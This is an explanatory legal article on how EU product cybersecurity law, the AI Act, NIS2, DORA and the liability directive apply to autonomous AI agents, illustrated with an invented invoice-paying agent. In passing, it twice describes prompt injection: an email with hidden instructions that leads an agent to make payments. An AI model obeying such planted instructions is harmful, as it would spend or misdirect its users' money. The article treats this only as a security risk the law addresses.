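# Does European product cybersecurity law cover autonomous AI agents?

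## The three laws, their dates and the kind of agent at issue

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of hardware and software, usually covers an AI agent that a customer installs, but not one that a customer reaches only through a website. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and carry them out through other programs, with little or no human approval of each step. The seller of a covered agent must secure it against attack, but the Act does not require the agent to behave well. For example, if an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in an email, that is a security failure, which the Act addresses. But if the agent misreads a genuine bill and pays ten times the right sum, there has been no attack, and the customer must seek a remedy outside the Act.

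Besides product cybersecurity law, the two main EU laws at issue are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and the revised Product Liability Directive, which determines when the maker of a defective product owes compensation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps eight sets of EU rules, including data protection law, that can bind an agent's provider alongside the AI Act.

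### Agents, permissions and an invented example

No EU law defines an AI agent. Nannini and colleagues describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools such as databases and browsers, carries out intermediate steps without asking each time, changes things outside itself (such as by sending mail or moving money), and adjusts its plan based on the results. They identify tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

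The missing definition probably does not keep agents outside the AI Act, which applies to "AI systems", roughly machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence their surroundings. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent meets every element of that test, and it is hard to see how one could fail it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions agentic AI but does not define it. It adds a list of technology codes that determine which outside assessors may examine which systems, and the last code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another code already covers systems based on general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to do many tasks. Most agents run on such models, so an ordinary agent may not belong under the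 code that names agentic AI. A seller's duties do not depend on the codes.

How much damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning its technical rights to do things such as read a mailbox or start a payment. In the earlier example of the planted email, an agent that can only read mail and report to its owner may produce a misleading summary. If the same model can also make payments, the email can cost money. The European Union legislators gave a related reason for covering even minor software: an attacker can use it to gain privileged access to a system or to move between systems. An attacker who exploits an agent with wide permissions can skip much of that work because the agent already has the access. For this reason too, Nannini and colleagues tell providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people,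 rather than with a classification of its architecture.

The invoice agent is an invented example of such a product. A small European vendor sells it as a program that companies install on their own computers. The program relies on a cloud service that the vendor built and runs, and on another company's language model. The agent reads mail from suppliers, writes entries into the accounts, and pays invoices of up to 5,000 euros without approval.

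Nannini and colleagues' survey of agents includes a similar category, finance agents that extract data from invoices, check it against purchase orders and trigger payment. For these agents they list data protection law, the AI Act's high-risk rules if the agent judges creditworthiness, and investment services law if it gives investment advice. They do not list the Cyber Resilience Act, but a vendor cannot infer from this that it does not apply. They sort agents by task, whereas whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends mostly on how the seller supplies the software, so an installed program can fall under it whatever its task.

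Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately, so the other company has duties for its model and the vendor has whatever duties apply to the agent.

### How EU product law works

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's high-risk rules both follow a method the EU has long used for toys, machines and medical devices. The common rules for this method are called the New Legislative Framework. According to the law firm CMS's *EU product rules overhaul* (2025), the framework governs CE marking, conformity assessment and harmonised technical rules, while a separate Market Surveillance Regulation governs enforcement.

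The legislature first writes essential requirements, which state goals and leave the technical means open. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals describe its requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", and the vendor of the invoice agent will find nothing in them about mailboxes or payment limits. European standards bodies then turn the goals into detail that a manufacturer can test against. Once the Commission cites such a standard, known as a harmonised standard, in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements it covers. A manufacturer does not have to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that the product conforms.

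Before selling a product, the manufacturer puts it through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer does this alone or brings in a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. The manufacturer also compiles a technical file of the evidence, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement; no authority licenses the product before sale, and in many cases no outsider has examined it. Market surveillance authorities in each member state check products after they go on sale, and can demand the file, order a fix or force a product off the market.

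A product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act can circulate freely, and member states may not add their own cybersecurity conditions for its sale on matters the Act covers. Under Recital 13, public and private bodies may still set stricter terms for what they buy. A company could therefore refuse an invoice agent that pays without approval, even if the agent carries a valid CE marking.

The method depends on standards, and the standards for AI are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. The framework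 may also change, because the Commission plans to revise it through a "European product act", which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described in June as forthcoming.

### What each law is for

The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act because products had widespread vulnerabilities and received security updates too rarely and unevenly, and because buyers lacked the information to choose secure ones (recital 1). The Act places most duties on the manufacturer, from the design of the product through a support period after sale. It treats a product together with the remote processing that the product needs, so the invoice agent's own cloud service matters to the product test. On 27 July 2026 the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Act. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that market surveillance authorities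 and notified bodies will probably look to it for a consistent reading.

The AI Act has a broader aim, the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, sets full requirements for high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, and imposes transparency duties on some limited-risk systems. It leaves the rest, which is most AI, largely unregulated. The high-risk requirements come closest to regulating an agent's conduct. According to the Digital Omnibus's recitals, they address bias, unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness as well as attacks by third parties. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is one depends mainly on its use, not on how much it is permitted to do, so an agent authorised to spend a company's money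 can still fall outside them.

Both of these laws set requirements that a seller must meet before sale, even if nobody is ever harmed, and both add duties that continue after release. The Product Liability Directive applies after harm has occurred. Its revised version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 text and expressly counts software as a product. A person who suffers damage can claim compensation in court by proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, without proving that the maker was careless. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, which limits its use against an agent that businesses buy. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, while the other two laws are regulations and bind companies directly.

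### When the rules apply

| Law | Date | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 10 December 2024 | Entry into force |
| | 11 June 2026 | Rules on designating conformity assessment bodies |
| | 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| | 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties, including the security requirements |
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
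| | 2 February 2025 | First eight bans |
| | 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| | 2 August 2026 | General start date, including transparency duties |
| | 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate or child abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| | 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the Act's listed uses |
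| | 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | New rules for products that go on the market after this date |

A copy of the invoice agent that goes on the market in January 2027 will fall under the new liability rules about eleven months before the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements start to apply. For that period, a court may have to decide whether an agent was defective even though no EU security requirement for such software applied yet.

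The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty has applied since September. The duty also covers products already on the market. The French text of the Act originally limited it to products marketed *on* 11 December 2027, but the European Union's *Rectificatif au règlement (UE) 2024/2847* (2025) changed "on" to "before". So a vendor that released the invoice agent in 2025 already has to report, although the security requirements will apply to that release only if the vendor substantially modifies it after 11 December 2027.

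### The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

High-risk duties for the listed uses were due on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) delayed them by sixteen months and delayed the duties for AI in regulated products by twelve. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, three days after publication. European Union legislators said the delay was needed because standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for supervision and assessment. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the transparency duties kept their date, because a seller who has heard only of "the delay" could miss that they already apply.

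*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That is mostly right for agents, because the amendment keeps the core high-risk requirements and adds none on tool use or permissions. But a few changes do matter to vendors of agents like the invoice agent.

One is a grace period. If a vendor has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can add more units of the same type and model without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For a machine, this exemption may last years, but software vendors change their products often, so an agent's vendor may lose it quickly.

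The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The amended text also expressly names suppliers of AI models and makes breaches subject to fines. If a customer's use made the invoice agent high-risk, the agent's vendor would have a stronger claim to the model company's help than before.

The amendment has also given the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The invoice agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise it under the AI Act. If the model's developer sold the same agent itself, the AI Office would normally supervise it instead.

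The amendment adds a paragraph to the AI Act that repeats a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, which itself is unchanged. Under this rule, a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection.

### Changes to the Cyber Resilience Act

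EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, marks the Cyber Resilience Act as changed, but the consolidated version there still has the original date, 20 November 2024. The change probably comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) on the European Health Data Space, whose full title lists the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws it amends. That regulation covers electronic health data and generally applies only from 26 March 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*. It does not affect an agent that pays invoices, but a vendor whose agent is part of a health record system should check it.

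The EU has also corrected errors in the Act. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) deletes a stray "No" from the title. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) matters more to small vendors because it corrects the exemption that spares micro and small manufacturers a fine if they miss the 24-hour deadline for a first report. The exemption originally didn't refer to the paragraph that sets fines for reporting failures, and the correction adds that reference.

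## Deciding whether an agent is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

Two articles of the Cyber Resilience Act determine whether it covers an agent. Article 3 defines a "product with digital elements" as a software or hardware product together with its remote data processing solutions, which are roughly the processing done elsewhere that the product needs and its maker is responsible for. Article 2 limits the Act to products that a company supplies on the EU market, that connect to a device or network in intended or foreseeable use, and that do not belong to an excluded sector. An agent that customers install will nearly always meet these conditions. It is harder to decide whether the Act covers the parts of an agent that run elsewhere. Most agents have such parts because few customers run a strong model on their own hardware.

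### The Commission's guidance

The main aid for reading these articles is the Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, although only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, said the guidance would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission appears to have adopted it since, because InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026) reports that it was published in the Official Journal on 17 November.

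A vendor of AI agents has to argue by analogy from the European Commission's examples of other products. The Commission's guidance contains 67 examples, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, but none of the five detailed use cases on remote processing is an AI agent or a hosted model. They are a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network. The draft put out for consultation in March, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (European Commission, 2026), has seven examples in its chapter on scope, including a printer, a fitness wearable and a microcontroller, and none involves AI. The draft mentions the Act's relationship with the AI Act only as a possible subject for later guidance.

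### Software, supply, connection and sector

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. On the draft's reading, this includes the binary instructions that a processor runs and source code in a programming language. An agent that a vendor sells as a folder of scripts is therefore a product, just like one with an installer. In one of the draft's examples, company A licenses source code for an internal platform to company B, which must adapt and compile it before use. Company A is responsible for the code it licensed, but not for B's later changes.

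Some things sold for use with agents do not fit this definition well. An instruction file, for example, may be a page of plain English that tells an agent how to close the monthly accounts. It can change the agent's behavior as much as a program could, but it is not written in a programming language, so it is probably not software when sold alone. It is similarly unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are software. A finished agent that includes either one is clearly software as a whole.

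The vendor must also supply the agent in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. Recital 15 lists signs of commercial activity other than charging a price, such as using the software as a platform to make money from other services, or requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free agent that works only with its maker's paid model subscription probably counts. Open-source software that its maker does not monetise generally falls outside the Act, and so does an agent that a company builds only for its own staff, because the company does not supply it to anyone else.

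AI companies often release agents as "previews" or "betas", but these labels give limited protection. According to the European Commission's draft, a developer who shares unfinished code for testing or review has not placed it on the market. The Act also lets manufacturers supply unfinished software that doesn't yet comply, but only for as long as they need to test it and gather feedback. A year-long preview in which paying customers let the agent settle real invoices would be hard to justify. The draft also excludes sample and demonstration code in tutorials, which is how many simple agents reach developers.

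The rules on supply also determine when a release is placed on the market, which will matter around 11 December 2027, when the security requirements start. Each unit of a machine is placed on the market separately. But when a manufacturer first offers a finished program for download, the draft treats it as having supplied "a virtually infinite number of copies" at once. Suppose the vendor first offers a version of the invoice agent on 1 December 2027 and a customer buys it the following March. That copy still counts as placed on the market on 1 December, so the requirements will not apply to it unless the vendor substantially modifies the program. This treatment covers only standalone software supplied digitally. If the vendor ships the program on USB sticks, each stick is a product with its own date.

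The data connection condition excludes almost no agents. A connection may be direct or indirect, physical or logical, and European Union legislators give files, network sockets and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs call each other, as examples of logical links. Under the draft guidance, a sender must also deliberately encode information that a receiver can decode, so a signal that merely switches a motor on is not data. The invoice agent exchanges data with a mail server, an accounting program and a bank. Even an agent that runs a small model on a laptop without internet access reads and writes files, and its users could foreseeably connect the laptop to a network.

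Article 2 excludes several types of product that have their own safety rules: medical devices, diagnostic devices, motor vehicles under the type-approval rules, certified aviation products and marine equipment. It also excludes products developed exclusively for national security or defence. These exclusions depend on the product's legal status, not the customer's industry. An agent that recommends drug doses may be a medical device and therefore excluded, but the Act still covers the invoice agent even if a hospital buys it.

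### Installed software and remotely run software

According to cyberresilienceact.eu's summary of the final guidance, whether software is a product depends on where it runs. A downloaded app, a browser extension or a locally installed client is a product because it runs on the user's device. Software that is only accessible through a browser is not a product by virtue of that access by itself.

The final guidance, as cyberresilienceact.eu summarises it, leaves little room to argue that a website-only agent is supplied for use. The March draft left more room, because its passage on release dates described each act of making software available "for download or remote access" as creating a new copy for the user. A lawyer could have relied on that wording. But remote access normally gives the user no copy of the program that does the work, and the argument conflicts with recital 12, under which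 the Act covers a cloud service only if it meets the definition of remote data processing.

It is more workable to ask whether the customer gets a program to run, or access to a program that somebody else runs, than to ask literally where the software runs. Nearly every modern website sends some code that runs in the user's browser, so a literal test would make almost every web application a product.

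A web application can still come under the Act as part of another product. Suppose customers of the invoice agent set its payment limit on a page of the vendor's website. The installed program needs that page to offer the setting, so the page is part of the product. The vendor's marketing site is not, because the program works just as well without it.

A small download can therefore bring a large remote system under the Act. If a vendor wraps its website-only agent in a desktop app, the app is a product, and the vendor's servers, which do all the computing, count as the app's remote processing. The same applies if customers must install a small connector before a web agent can reach their accounts.

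### Remote data processing and the invoice agent

Under Article 3(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), remote data processing must meet three conditions: it takes place at a distance, its software was designed and developed by the manufacturer or under the manufacturer's responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The installed part of the invoice agent is the product itself, so the test applies only to the vendor's cloud service and the other company's model.

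"At a distance" has a broad meaning. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a commercial summary of the draft guidance, lists public and private clouds, edge computing and local servers on the manufacturer's own premises. Both remote parts of the invoice agent qualify. If the vendor shipped a small model that ran inside the installed program, that model would be a component of the product rather than remote processing.

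The second element is whether the product would lose a function without the service. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's account of the final guidance, stresses that losing any function is enough, even if it isn't a core one. If the invoice agent could still read mail and draft entries without its cloud service but could no longer send payments, the service would qualify. A manual alternative doesn't automatically change this, so the vendor cannot exclude the service merely because an accountant could log in to the bank and pay by hand.

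A cloud service with an automatic local fallback is harder to classify. If the service failed and the program went on making the same payments through a local route, the service's absence would not prevent the program from doing anything. The ORC Working Group's *What is considered remote data processing?*, written for open-source developers, offers an answer that would still include the service, because it counts any user-facing feature that relies on remote processing, even if the product also offers that feature locally. The group has not reviewed this answer, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 3(2). In practice, a local fallback rarely does everything the remote version does, and what it leaves out would often be a separate function.

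The third element depends on who developed the software, not who owns the servers. The invoice vendor wrote the agent's cloud service, so the service is part of the product even if it runs on machines rented from a large cloud company. SCHUTZWERK treats a manufacturer-operated update service the same way. It advises manufacturers to keep a one-page map showing, for each remote function, how the product behaves without it, who is responsible for the software and where the data goes. This map would be a good first document for an agent vendor to write, because the vendor may not notice how many functions depend on a remote call until it lists them.

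The Act can cover an agent's cloud service without regulating the vendor's whole company. Under recital 11, the requirements for remote processing do not extend to managing risks to the manufacturer's networks and systems as a whole. Sorena reports that the draft also excludes the underlying hardware from the product, although the manufacturer must still assess the risks that hardware creates. The product includes the code that checks and sends a payment, but not the vendor's payroll system.

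### Whether another company's model belongs to the product

The hosted model clearly meets the first two elements, because it runs at a distance and the agent cannot interpret an invoice without it. The dispute is whether the model's software was developed "under the responsibility" of the agent's vendor.

On the narrow reading, the model service was not developed under the vendor's responsibility. Article 3(2) ties responsibility to the design and development of the software, and the vendor did neither. It chose a finished service that the model company sells to many customers. Recital 11's phrase "by or on behalf of the manufacturer" suggests work that a manufacturer commissions. Recital 12 more directly excludes cloud services that others design and develop outside the manufacturer's responsibility. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025),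 an industry association paper, adopts this reading and excludes general-purpose cloud services whose provider did not develop them specifically for the product. The association's members have an interest in a narrow law, but the final guidance is close to its position on storage. According to SCHUTZWERK, a third party's generic storage service is normally not remote data processing, because the manufacturer did not develop the software.

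The broad reading starts from the fact that legislators wrote "on behalf of" in the recital but "under the responsibility of" in the binding article. The article's phrase could include software that a manufacturer selects and builds its product around. The model's output also determines whether the agent pays an invoice, whereas storage only keeps the invoice. Finally, the aim in recital 11 is for manufacturers to secure their products "in their entirety", wherever the processing happens, and it would be odd if that left out the part of an agent that plans its actions.

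The narrow reading is probably right for an ordinary hosted model. Most of what the vendor contributes to the model's behaviour, such as its standing instructions and the list of tools it may call, is already part of the product because it is in the installed program or the cloud service. The broad reading would add software that the vendor cannot inspect or repair. It would also be hard to limit to AI, because almost any outside service that a product needs could count as part of the product.

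But the answer can change with the vendor's role. If the vendor commissions a custom model for the invoice agent, the developer works on the vendor's behalf and the model is probably part of the product. The same is likely if the vendor downloads a model with public weights and runs it within its own cloud service, because the vendor then decides what the service contains and can change it. A hosted model that the vendor fine-tunes, or trains further on its own examples, is harder to classify. The vendor has shaped the model's behaviour, but another company wrote and runs the software that does the processing.

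The narrow reading has an awkward result when a model company sells its own agent. If a desktop agent calls a hosted model from the same company, that company has developed both, and the model service meets all three elements. The service is then part of the model company's product but not part of the invoice agent, even though both agents use it. A customer comparing the two would have no reason to expect this difference.

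The vendor must consider the model's security even if the model is outside the product. SCHUTZWERK explains that a third party's remote service remains a security-relevant dependency, which the manufacturer must assess like a component, with as much care as the risk warrants. That risk is considerable for the invoice agent because it can make payments.

### Delivery forms

The verdicts below come from applying the tests above to each form of agent. They assume that a company supplies the agent commercially in the EU and that no sector exclusion applies. Most are not supported by an official example.

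| Form | Covered by the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tool | Yes | The customer runs it on a computer, where it reads files and calls other programs. Supplying it as source code makes no difference. |
| Editor extension | Yes | It runs inside a code editor on the user's device, much like a browser extension. |
| Desktop app | Yes | The app is a product, together with any cloud service that its maker developed and that it needs. |
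| Browser with a built-in agent | Yes | The user installs the browser and the agent as one product. |
| Phone assistant | Yes | A preinstalled assistant is normally part of the phone; one that the user downloads is a product of its own. |
| Website-only agent | Generally no | The customer gets access to software that the vendor runs. The verdict changes if an installed product needs the site. |
| Bare API | Generally no | The customer sends requests and receives results, but no program. A code library that the vendor supplies with the API may be a separate product. |
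| Tool connector | Depends | One that the customer installs is a product. One that runs only on its maker's servers is generally not, unless the maker's own product needs it. |
| Robot | Yes | It combines hardware and software, and the maker's remote control service can be part of it. |
| Agent built in-house | No | The company uses the agent itself and supplies it to nobody. If it later sells the agent, the answer changes. |

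A tool connector is a small program that gives an agent access to another system, such as a calendar or a customer database. Connectors often hold the password or key that lets the agent use its permission. Many are free open-source code, which the Act generally does not cover unless someone monetises it. A company could therefore buy an agent that complies with the Act and link it to the company's accounts through a connector that the Act does not cover.

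A bank that builds an agent only for its own staff is outside the Act, but other manufacturers may have to secure the commercial software it uses to build the agent. If the bank puts a payment agent in the app that its customers download, it supplies software to the public. According to Noerr, a law firm, the final guidance includes specific advice on classifying banking apps as products with digital elements. So being a regulated bank does not by itself keep a company's app outside the Act.

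### What covers a website-only agent instead

Recital 12 leaves cloud services that fall outside the Act to the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 law on the cybersecurity of organisations in important sectors. EU legislators name software as a service, which customers use over the internet, among the cloud services NIS2 covers. NIS2 generally applies to cloud providers that are at least medium-sized, meaning they have roughly fifty or more staff, or an annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed 10 million euros.

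Under NIS2, a provider must manage the risks to the systems it uses to deliver its services. Its duties include access control, incident handling, backups, supplier security and secure development. Its management must approve and oversee these measures. A provider that suffers a significant incident has 24 hours to warn the authorities, 72 hours to give them more detail, and about another month to report in full.

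These duties overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act's, but they apply to the organisation rather than to each product. If a company large enough for NIS2 offered the invoice agent only through a website, an authority could ask how the company protects the keys to its customers' mailboxes, who on its staff can use them and how it would detect a break-in. The company would not have to put the agent through a conformity assessment before launch, sign a declaration for it, apply a CE marking or promise customers a support period. A buyer would therefore have no product document to check and would have to rely on the contract, a voluntary certificate or its own questions.

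NIS2 also affects some vendors through their customers. A hospital or energy company covered by the directive has to consider the security of its suppliers and, according to recital 13, may therefore demand more secure products than the Cyber Resilience Act requires. A small vendor that wants such a customer may have to accept contractual security terms even though neither law binds it directly.

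The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial entities to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and control their dependence on technology suppliers. If an insurer uses a website-only invoice agent, its contract with the vendor must cover matters such as where the vendor processes data, how the vendor will help after an incident and when the insurer can terminate. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the insurer also needs audit rights and an exit plan. European supervisors oversee the few suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector, but DORA affects an ordinary agent vendor mostly through its customers' contracts.

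DORA can apply alongside the Cyber Resilience Act. If the insurer installs the invoice agent, the vendor has product duties for the software and the insurer has separate duties for it under DORA. The European Commission's draft lists the relationship between the two laws as another possible subject for later guidance.

A small vendor that offers its agent to ordinary businesses only through a website may fall outside all of these rules. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of any size, but a website-only agent is not a product under the Act, and a ten-person company is usually too small for NIS2. Data protection law would still require the company to secure personal data in the mail and invoices its agent handles, but a theft through payment to a fake supplier need not involve a breach of personal data.

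### Whether the line makes sense for agents

The best argument against the line is that an agent can hold the same permissions on either side of it. The installed invoice agent and a website version could read the same mailbox and start the same payments. An email with hidden instructions could mislead either one, and the customer would lose the same amount. The website version may even be a more attractive target, because its vendor probably keeps all its customers' access keys in one place. The legislators were concerned that attackers can use even minor software as a way in, and that concern applies wherever the agent runs.

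The line also lets vendors avoid the Act's product duties by withdrawing a desktop app and offering the same agent through a browser. Customers then face the same security risks without the protection of those duties, and if the vendor is small, NIS2 may not impose others in their place.

There are still good reasons to distinguish software that customers install from services they use remotely. Once a customer installs a program, the copy is partly outside the vendor's control, and old versions can stay in use for years with known security holes. Product law therefore requires vendors to provide updates and support. A website operator, by contrast, can usually fix the service for everyone at once. If remote access were enough to make software a product, the Act would also cover online shops, booking sites and bank portals, which their operators change constantly. Larger operators would then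 have two overlapping sets of security duties.

The argument from updates is weaker for agents than for most software. An outdated copy of an agent is dangerous, but much of the risk exists from the first day, because it depends on what the vendor lets the agent do and which actions need approval first. Moving the agent to a website doesn't reduce that risk. Even so, redefining every online service as a product seems a poor remedy. It would be more proportionate to remove the NIS2 size threshold for services that can spend money or change records on a customer's behalf, although buyers would still not get a technical file or a CE marking.

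The distinction between installed and website agents may matter less than it appears for a vendor that offers both. If the installed invoice agent and the website version use the same cloud service, the vendor has to secure that service for the installed product, and most of that work also benefits its website customers. The distinction matters most for companies that offer nothing to install.

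## Identifying the manufacturer

The manufacturer of an agent is usually the company whose name is on it. The vendor is therefore the manufacturer of the invoice agent, even though another company trained the model and volunteers may have written much of the program's code. A company can become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act without meaning to, for instance by reselling an agent under its own brand. The AI Act divides responsibility differently, so the same company may have major responsibilities under one law and none under the other.

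### Roles under the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 3 defines the manufacturer as the person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark, even if the product is free. If a vendor hires freelancers to write the whole invoice agent, the manufacturer is still the vendor, not the freelancers.

An importer is a person or company in the EU that places a product on the EU market that bears the name of a person or company outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available without affecting its properties. Both mainly check the manufacturer's work. The importer must make sure the manufacturer carried out the conformity assessment and drew up the technical file, while the distributor checks for the CE marking and the accompanying documents. Neither may supply a product that it has reason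 to think does not comply, and both must tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities they learn of. If an American company lets European customers download an agent from its own website, there is no importer, and the American company has to meet the manufacturer's duties itself.

The Act also creates the role of open-source software steward, for organisations that support free software without selling it. A steward's duties are much lighter than a manufacturer's.

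### How another party becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 21, an importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it. Article 22 extends the rule to anyone else who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available on the market. A substantial modification is a change made after the product went on the market that either affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it.

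If a modification does not affect the security of the product as a whole, the modifier is responsible only for the modified part and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's final guidance. Suppose a consultancy resells the invoice agent with a new module that reads photographed receipts. If the module cannot affect payments, the consultancy may be responsible for the module alone. If the consultancy replaces the code that checks payments against the 5,000-euro limit, it has changed the security of the whole agent and becomes responsible for all of it.

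The rule for integration is stricter. A company that assembles components into a new product and markets it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted every component. Most agents are made this way. The invoice vendor combined a framework (a code library for building agents), some connectors and a hosted model into a new product, so it cannot limit its responsibility to the parts it wrote.

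A consultancy would often rather count as a modifier than as an integrator, because it would be responsible for less. Which one it is probably depends on what customers receive. If they receive the vendor's invoice agent, under the vendor's name, with one component changed, the consultancy has modified it. If they receive a finance assistant under the consultancy's name that contains the invoice agent, the consultancy has integrated the agent into its own product.

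Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), also a law firm's summary, says that the final guidance treats modules that a company offers for separate purchase, licensing or subscription as standalone products. If the invoice vendor sold the payment function as an add-on, it would be the manufacturer of two products.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to the manufacturer is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that develops an AI system and puts it into service for its own use is also a provider, so a bank that builds an agent only for its staff is a provider under the AI Act, although it is not a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional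 purposes. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's provider and deployer may or may not be the same company.

Article 25 sets out when someone else becomes the provider, but only for high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Customers are most likely to become providers in this last way, because changing a system's purpose may require no programming.

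The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still give the new provider information, reasonable technical access and other help. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A small vendor that does not want to support a customer's recruitment project should include this restriction in its instructions before a customer asks for help.

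A reseller that puts its own name on the ordinary invoice agent becomes its manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, but Article 25 of the AI Act does not make the reseller a provider, because the agent is not high-risk. If the reseller had commissioned the agent, it would be the provider under the AI Act's basic definition. For high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the reseller and the vendor allocate the duties by contract. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such provision for rebranded products, so their contract may settle who does the work and who pays for it, but an authority can still hold the reseller responsible.

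### The parties behind an agent

The table assumes an installed agent and a company that acts commercially in the EU, unless a row says otherwise.

| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Generally no role for a hosted model; manufacturer of any agent it sells for installation | Provider of the model, and of any agent it sells |
| Author of an agent framework | Manufacturer of the framework if it sells it; steward or no role if the framework is free | Usually no role in the finished agent |
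| Vendor who assembles and brands the agent | Manufacturer of the whole agent | Provider of the agent |
| Reseller | Distributor, or importer if the vendor is outside the EU; manufacturer if it uses its own name | Importer or distributor, with duties only if the agent is high-risk; provider if it rebrands a high-risk agent |
| Maker of a tool connector | Manufacturer of a connector that it sells for installation; often no role if the connector is free | Usually no role in the finished agent |
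| Employer who grants new permissions | No role, unless it supplies the changed agent to others | Deployer; provider if it gives the agent a high-risk purpose |
| User who writes instructions | No role | No separate role as an employee; deployer if self-employed and using the agent for work |

The model company has no Cyber Resilience Act duties for the agent, even though it has the most influence over what the agent does. This is because of how the Act treats hosted services. The AI Act partly makes up for this by giving the model company its own duties, but these concern the model in general. They don't require the company to consider whether the model is safe to use with a particular customer's bank account.

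The developer of an agent framework and the vendor that builds an agent on it might each assume that the other has dealt with security. If the developer sells a framework that runs every tool call from a model without checking it, the developer is responsible for that flaw as the manufacturer of a component. The vendor must still deliver a secure agent. If the framework is free and open-source, the vendor does not become responsible for the framework's own compliance, even if the vendor's staff contribute code to it, according to the European Commission's March draft. Such a framework may have no manufacturer, so the vendor's assessment of its own agent could be the only one that covers the framework.

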